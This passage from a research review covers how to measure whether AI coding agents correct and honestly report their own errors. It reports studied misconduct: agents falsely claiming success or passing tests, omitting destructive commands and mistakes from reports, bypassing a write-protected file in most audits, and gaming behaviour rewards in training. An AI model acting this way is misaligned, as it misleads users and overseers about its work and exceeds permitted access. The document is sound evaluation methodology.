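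Sometimes only the report is wrong. The agent that miscounted the to-do items had created the right files, so it only needed to correct the number. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had to correct its claim and also push the work to the right one. A study should count errors in the report separately from errors in the work, because an agent may withdraw a false claim and still leave the work unfinished.

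### Do agents retract false reports?

Yang and colleagues selected only cases where the agent admitted or corrected its claim, so those 297 cases don't show how often agents do this. Dividing 297 by the original 1,221 annotations wouldn't give a retraction rate either, since the researchers also dropped cases for missing records and other problems. All these retractions followed a user's challenge, so they are prompted corrections.

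Agents often admitted a mistake at the start of a longer repair. From the first report to the last work on the problem, these cases took an average of 4.3 user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). The agent that had pushed to the wrong repository tried another branch name, which changed nothing. It later found the contributor's own copy of the repository and pushed the work there.

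To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers took a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. These figures include claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true.

They don't report whether agents later retracted any of the claims in this sample. Following those 162 sessions to the end would give the first measure of how often agents doing real coding work withdraw a claim before the user objects.

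The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, alongside the same model with a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |
| Average F1 over both classes | 93% | 80% |

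These rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector would have missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. The researchers warn that their own annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case its real performance would be worse.

### Comparing the final message with the commands

Simpler checks need no language model. In Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, coding agents work in small repositories that record their commands and changes to files. A program compares these records with the final message, using counts and fixed lists of phrases. It flags a run if the agent:

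- claims that the tests pass without having run any;
- runs a destructive command and never mentions it;
- edits files and then writes almost nothing.

Parikh tested 14 combinations of agent and model, each in 18 runs. Gemini CLI did at least one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The paper doesn't break down these totals to show how many runs involved a false claim about tests.

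With so few runs, the gap between five and two could easily be chance. Finding no cases in 18 runs isn't conclusive either, because an agent that does one of these things in a tenth of its runs has a 15% chance of not doing it in any of the 18.

Among failed runs, false claims of success are much more common in some settings than in others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the systems they were working on. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could change the system, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In telecom tasks where the simulated customer could also act, they did so in 3%. In a set of simulated apps, coding agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures where they stated explicitly whether they had finished. On Terminal-Bench, as mentioned earlier, agents fabricated success in 26% of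 failed runs.

### Counting the mistakes that a report flags

All these methods start with what the agent wrote. To count flagged mistakes, a researcher should start with a list of errors from the log, note whether the agent repaired each one, and then look for each error in the agent's messages. This gives two rates:

- the share of repaired errors that the agent mentioned;
- the share of unrepaired errors that the agent mentioned.

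The second rate is 88% for the agent that mentioned 35 of its 40 unrepaired errors and 13% for the agent that mentioned 5 of its 40. The search for mentions should cover both the session's last message and the report on the request in which the error occurred.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's method would need an extra type of claim for admitted mistakes and a stricter rule for matching claims to actions. If the library agent wrote "My first change to `fees.py` broke renewals", the current rule would match the claim to step 2, where the agent only read the file. The correct match is the faulty edit at step 3, together with the failed tests at step 4.

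FaithDetector detects unfaithful claims, so it wouldn't flag a report that leaves out every mistake. Yang and colleagues recognise that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. A version that measures whether agents report their mistakes would check whether the report mentions each known error. The existing detector could then check any claim that the agent had fixed it. A general warning such as "there may be remaining issues" shouldn't count as mentioning an error.

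A judge could label whether the agent in each of Tang and colleagues' episodes had disclosed the problem before the developer complained about it. This would separate problems the agent had hidden or missed from work it had openly left unfinished. It wouldn't cover errors that no developer raised.

Parikh's check could search the agent's final message for the names of tests that failed after its own edits. This is easy to do, but it would miss "I broke renewals at first" unless the test's name contained "renewals". A person would also have to read the matches, since an agent may name a failed test only to deny causing the failure.

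The search rules can change the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts an agent as claiming success if any of its last three messages claims success and the final message contains no hedge. An independent program written to the same rules found a passing last test followed by a claim of success 56.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the original. The hedge rule could also hide false claims, because an agent that ends every message with "let me know if anything looks off" might never count as claiming success.

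## How far the labels can be trusted, and how to design a study

Most of the rates in these studies depend on labels that people or language models assigned to parts of transcripts. If the labels are wrong, a larger sample makes the rates more precise but no more accurate. The label that matters most for self-correction, "the agent fixed this without being asked", is one of the least tested.

### What the main studies checked

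| Study | Label | Cases checked by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The breakdown is genuine | 200 | 93% genuine |
| Tang and colleagues | Who resolved it | 34 | 88% accuracy |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | The log supports the agent's claim | 99 | 56% agreement |
| *Failure as a Process* | Cause of the decisive error | 1,184 | Kappa 0.83 |

Tang and colleagues first read 100 of the episodes that GPT-5.4 had extracted. The model had flagged some behaviour that the developer hadn't complained about. It had also recorded failures that the log couldn't confirm, such as an agent not making an edit that might have been made outside the recorded chat. The researchers therefore added the second pass, which kept 53.9% of the episodes.

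That pass depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers removed the definitions of eight kinds of invalid episode, the share of episodes it kept in a test rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. They read 30 of the newly accepted episodes and rejected 27. A judge told only to find "self-correction" would have to rely on its own definition. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng et al., 2026) recommends defining a concept in explicit, observable terms before writing a judge's instructions.

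The 93% (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%) shows that most of the final episodes were real breakdowns. Annotators also checked for missed episodes by rating the method's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average rating was 1.77. But neither figure measures whether the judge could recognise a self-correction.

The 88% is more relevant to that question, but it comes from only 34 episodes, and its interval runs from 73% to 95%. Self-corrections made up 2.99% of resolved episodes, so a random sample of 34 would contain about one. If the sample had the same mix as the full data, a judge that labelled every episode "fixed after pushback" would have scored about 91%. Reading all 45 episodes labelled as self-corrections would be a better check, and someone could do it in a day or two.

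A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.4 in 94% of cases about who had resolved an episode. This figure has the same weakness, since two models can agree that often by both choosing the most common answer.

### What kappa measures

In the plan-and-report study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether their judge could tell which claims the log supported. A person labelled 99 claims without seeing the judge's answers:

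| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

They agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judge called 67% of the claims supported, and the person called 36% supported. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.36 + 0.33 × 0.64). Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement goes beyond that:

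kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge's agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge also erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported, and rejected only 7 of the 36 supported ones. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the judge's figure that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. In their other check, the model that extracted agents' plans did better, scoring an F1 of 0.81 on 50 passages, above the minimum of 0.75 they had set beforehand.

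An earlier round of the claims check included a middle answer, "partial", and 77% of the judgements used it. An "unclear" label is useful in a study of self-correction, but the instructions need to define when it applies, or readers may use it for most of the difficult cases.

*Failure as a Process* reports much better agreement, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.94. For the timing of errors, it uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when annotators choose nearby steps. But if both annotators started from Claude Opus 4.6's draft of the labels, some of their agreement may come from that draft. Labelling a sample without the draft would show how much. The paper reports double annotation only for failed runs, so the agreement figures don't cover the finding that agents recovered from an error in 71% of successful runs.

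Tang's group reported percentage agreement instead of kappa because kappa can be low when almost every case has the same label. But percentage agreement can hide serious disagreement about a rare label. Suppose two readers each mark 3 of 100 episodes as self-corrections, with only one in common. They agree on 96% of all episodes but on only one of the five that either marked, and kappa is 0.31. Publishing the full table of counts lets others calculate whichever measure they prefer.

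### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose agents corrected themselves in 3% of 10,000 episodes, and a judge correctly labels 90% of the self-corrections (its sensitivity) and 97% of the other episodes (its specificity).

| | Self-corrected | Not self-corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Labelled "self-corrected" | 270 | 291 | 561 |

The judge's labels give a self-correction rate of 5.6%, nearly double the true rate, and 52% of the episodes it flags are false positives. It wrongly flags only a small share of the episodes without self-correction, but those episodes are so common that the false positives outnumber the real self-corrections it finds.

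*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 23%.

This judge would report 3% even if no agent had ever corrected itself, almost exactly the 2.99% that Tang and colleagues found. They don't give the specificity for that label, so the 45 episodes behind their figure could be mostly false alarms. The figure could also be nearly right, since a specificity of 99.5% would produce only about seven.

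The false-correction rate is often small too, so it has the same problem. If a model changes 1% of its correct outputs to wrong ones, the rate measured with this judge would be 3.9%, which overstates the damage from self-checking about fourfold.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate can be recovered from the reported one with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

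true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example above, this gives

(0.0561 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0261 / 0.87 = 0.03,

which is the correct 3%. The formula corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which of the 561 hits are false, so anyone who wants to study individual self-corrections still has to read them.

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. With 100 known self-corrections and 100 other episodes, the interval for the example runs from 0% to about 6%, which is almost useless. With 1,000 other episodes instead of 100, it narrows to about 1.6% to 4.3%.

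When an event is rare, most of the labelling effort should go into cases where it didn't happen. But at a rate of 3%, someone would have to read about 3,300 random episodes to find 100 real self-corrections. Searching for "I made a mistake" would be faster, but it would find the corrections that a judge is most likely to recognise, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In the 99-claim check, the judge found 41% of the unsupported claims and accepted 81% of the supported ones, which gives a denominator of about 0.22. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate would therefore move the corrected rate by about 4.6 points. With a judge this weak, improving it would be a better use of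 time than correcting its results.

Another assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same throughout the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers need this assumption if they reuse one calibration set for several models. It could easily fail for self-correction, because a judge may detect a larger share of the repairs made by an agent that announces them than by one that fixes errors silently. Each agent and each kind of trigger therefore needs its own calibration cases.

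The formula can give a negative rate if the judge reports fewer hits than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to compare reviewers' comments on scientific papers, set such results to zero. Its judge had a specificity of 0.968, so any rate below 3.2% in the judge's raw output became zero.

The formula is no use if the judge reports no cases. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe this problem in their company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

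The judge behind the agent often identified what was wrong. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of those notes under brand voice. The quality check also didn't use those scores.

A judge of self-correction needs to label the error, what triggered the repair, and the result separately. It also needs to read the whole sequence, because a self-correction usually involves at least two separate steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that problems spread over several turns escaped detection most often.

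### Sessions and events missing from the data

A better judge doesn't make up for sessions missing from the sample. Tang and colleagues say that relying on developers who chose to share their logs favours early adopters and underrepresents private projects, internal company work and weaker agents. The effect on correction rates is hard to predict, because early adopters may have better tests, which help agents find errors, or they may step in sooner, before the agent can correct itself.

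SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose output the user discarded completely. This probably inflates the measured self-correction rate, because an uncorrected mistake is a plausible reason to discard the output. Suppose 100 sessions each contain one error, and agents correct 60 of them. If users discard all the output from 20 of the 40 sessions with uncorrected errors, the data will show 60 corrections in 80 sessions, or 75% instead of 60%.

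Developers also fix some errors by hand without mentioning them. Tang and colleagues expect this to happen more with small coding errors than with ignored instructions, because a developer can quickly fix a typo but will probably complain if the agent ignores a rule. Where the log shows who wrote each line, researchers can look for human edits to code the agent had just written. Some of those edits will be matters of taste, so someone has to check whether the agent's version was wrong.

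Shortening transcripts can also remove corrections. Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns, and tested the effect by rerunning 30 sessions in full. Of the episodes found in either version, 81.8% were found in both. This is fairly reassuring for their study, since they were looking for complaints and kept users' messages whole. But we can learn little from it about repairs that agents make within a single turn.

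Sessions from the same repository also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated sessions. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation that lies between repositories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found values from 0.08 to 0.16 for their three main measures in SWE-chat.

A standard way to estimate the equivalent number of independent sessions is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of sessions per repository and r is the correlation between sessions in the same repository. If the 5,851 sessions were spread evenly over the 205 repositories, a correlation of 0.155 would make them equivalent to about 1,100 independent sessions. The actual spread is far from even. In one filtered set of SWE-chat sessions, about 31% came from the logging tool's own repository.

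Researchers can limit the number of sessions from each repository and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories instead of single sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method with scientific papers. It redrew the set of papers 10,000 times, varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to each result, so the spread of the results reflected both differences between papers and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

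Finally, some agents check their work because they were instructed to. A system prompt or project file may include "rerun the tests after every edit" or "review your answer before replying". A resulting correction still counts as spontaneous here, because nobody asked for that particular change. But comparing such an agent with one that has no such instruction would partly measure the effect of the instruction. Where the instructions are available, a study should record them and compare sessions that have similar instructions.

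### Rewarding a marker

If developers reward a model for showing signs of self-correction, the model may learn to produce the signs without making fewer mistakes. The easiest sign to produce is wording, because adding "Wait, I made a mistake" after any answer takes only a few tokens.

The nearest direct evidence comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. It describes a training run in which an agent earned separate rewards for correct answers and for certain behaviours. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell, because the agent had learned to collect the behaviour rewards without getting more answers right. The guide recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct.

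No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rewarded a self-correction marker and measured the effect on real corrections, so the rest of this argument is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

Rewarding a self-correction marker only when the answer is correct would stop a model from gaining reward by apologising for an answer that stays wrong, but the model could still gain reward by adding "let me double-check" to answers it would have got right anyway.

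Rewarding actions instead of words would be harder to exploit, but an agent could still break something and fix it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns rewards for cleaning up messes and may create more messes to clean up. A coding agent could write a faulty line, run the test, see it fail and repair the line. This correction could meet all five conditions for a genuine one, and the finished code would pass the tests, so the agent would get the bonus even under the guide's remedy.

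If training rewards a careless draft followed by a repair more than code that works the first time, it will favour careless drafts, even if the agent doesn't plan to write them.

Rewarding the correction rate has the same weakness. An agent that makes ten errors and fixes five has a rate of 50%. If it adds ten easy errors and fixes them all, its rate rises to 75%, but the same five errors remain. To catch this, a study should report how many errors the agent made and how many it left unfixed, as well as its correction rate. Researchers also need to remeasure a phrase's likelihood ratio for each new model version, since training may have changed how often the model uses the phrase.

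### Continuing real sessions

Real sessions happen only once, so they can't show whether an agent would have fixed an error if the test had failed a step later. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a method that could help. Lim and Neo cut a real session at a natural point and let another model continue from there. An auditor model writes the user's next messages and the tool results. A judge reads the whole transcript but labels only the new part.

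They used this method to study overeagerness, going beyond what the user asked for. They chose 100 SWE-chat sessions from 41 repositories, with at most four from any repository. Three models continued each session in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, and the judge checked whether the agent edited files anyway.

The continuations looked about as realistic as the original sessions. A judge compared transcripts with unrelated real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the continuation 42% of the time, the original session 43% of the time, and an audit that an auditor had invented from scratch 29% of the time. This comparison used only ten of the original sessions, so it needs repeating on a larger set. In five of the 900 audits, the model seemed unsure whether the situation was real, but no model stated outright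 that it was a test.

Lim and Neo's results also show that an instruction can greatly change how models behave. In a scenario with a write-protected file, the three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. After the researchers added a project rule against this, two models stopped completely and the third still did it in 13% of audits.

Continuation audits could be adapted to study self-correction, though nobody has yet tested them for this. A researcher could cut a session just after a confirmed error, before a test or a user exposed it, and add an unrelated user request, ideally in the real developer's own words. Running the agent many times from that point would show how often it finds the error unaided. The experiment suggested earlier, in which an error message is hidden in half of the runs, would also work here.

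Running the same procedure from points with no known error would give the false-correction rate. Restarting from successively later points would show how long an error remains recoverable.

The method would need three changes. First, the same model version should write both the opening and the continuation of each session, if it is still available. In Lim and Neo's audits, Claude Code wrote the openings and non-Claude models continued them. Fixing another model's mistake is not self-correction, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models treat errors in their own text differently.

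The tool results also need to be real. Lim and Neo's auditor made them up without access to the full codebase, so it could report that a test had passed when the code was still broken. Lim and Neo suggest using the repository states saved with SWE-chat sessions, which would let researchers restore the code and run the tests.

Each audit also had at most three exchanges, which may be too few for an agent to return to its earlier work. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent never encountered the situation the scenario was meant to test. Never reopening a faulty file counts as a failure to self-correct only if the agent had enough time to return to it.

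Lim and Neo compared 30 of the judge's labels with those of a person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts. Leaving out two cases that were impossible to decide, the person agreed with the judge on every case in two of the three scenarios, but on only 7 out of 10 in the questions-only scenario. In the three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Under the written definition, any edit counted, but the person counted only edits that affected how the program worked. A study of self-correction could have the same problem unless its instructions specify whether fixing a comment counts.

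### A protocol

1. **Draw the sample.** Choose sessions at random within each repository, with a limit on how many any one repository can contribute. Don't select sessions because they contain a complaint, a revert or the word "wait". Record the agent, model version, project instructions, and any missing thinking text or tool results. Set the definitions and the minimum acceptable agreement before looking at the results.

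2. **Find the errors independently.** Run tests on the code after each edit, compare the code with the user's instructions, and look at later bug fixes. The people searching for errors shouldn't see the agent's comments about its own work. Two separate searches give a rough idea of how many errors both have missed. If one finds 80 errors, the other finds 60, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40, or 120. This is probably too low, because an error that is easy for one search to find is often easy for the other.

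3. **Label the triggers without showing the outcome.** Give readers the transcript only up to the agent's first attempt at a repair, or an equivalent stretch if there was none. They decide whether the agent had seen a failed test, a warning or an objection. Different readers then decide whether the error is gone. If the same people saw both parts, knowing that a repair had worked might affect how they described its cause.

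4. **Match the error-free stretches.** For each error, find a stretch of work with no known error and a similar task, length and place in the session. If the agent saw a failed test after the error, choose a stretch where a test failed for a reason it hadn't caused. These comparisons show how often the agent uses the same wording when it has nothing to correct, and how often it damages work that was fine.

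5. **Have two people label each case.** They should work from the transcript, not from a model's draft, and settle their differences only after both have finished. Publish the table of counts with kappa. Rare labels need extra cases, which researchers must weight when estimating rates for the whole sample.

6. **Correct for the judge's errors.** If a language model labels the remaining sessions, measure its sensitivity and specificity separately for each agent and trigger. Use the Rogan-Gladen formula for the totals and resample repositories for the confidence intervals. If the judge reports only a few dozen self-corrections, read them all, and read a random sample of the cases it rejected to estimate how many it missed.

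7. **Report both rates.** Give the correction rate and the false-correction rate for each trigger, with the number of cases behind them, since a low false-correction rate can still do a lot of damage when most of the work was sound. Also report how many errors remain at the end.
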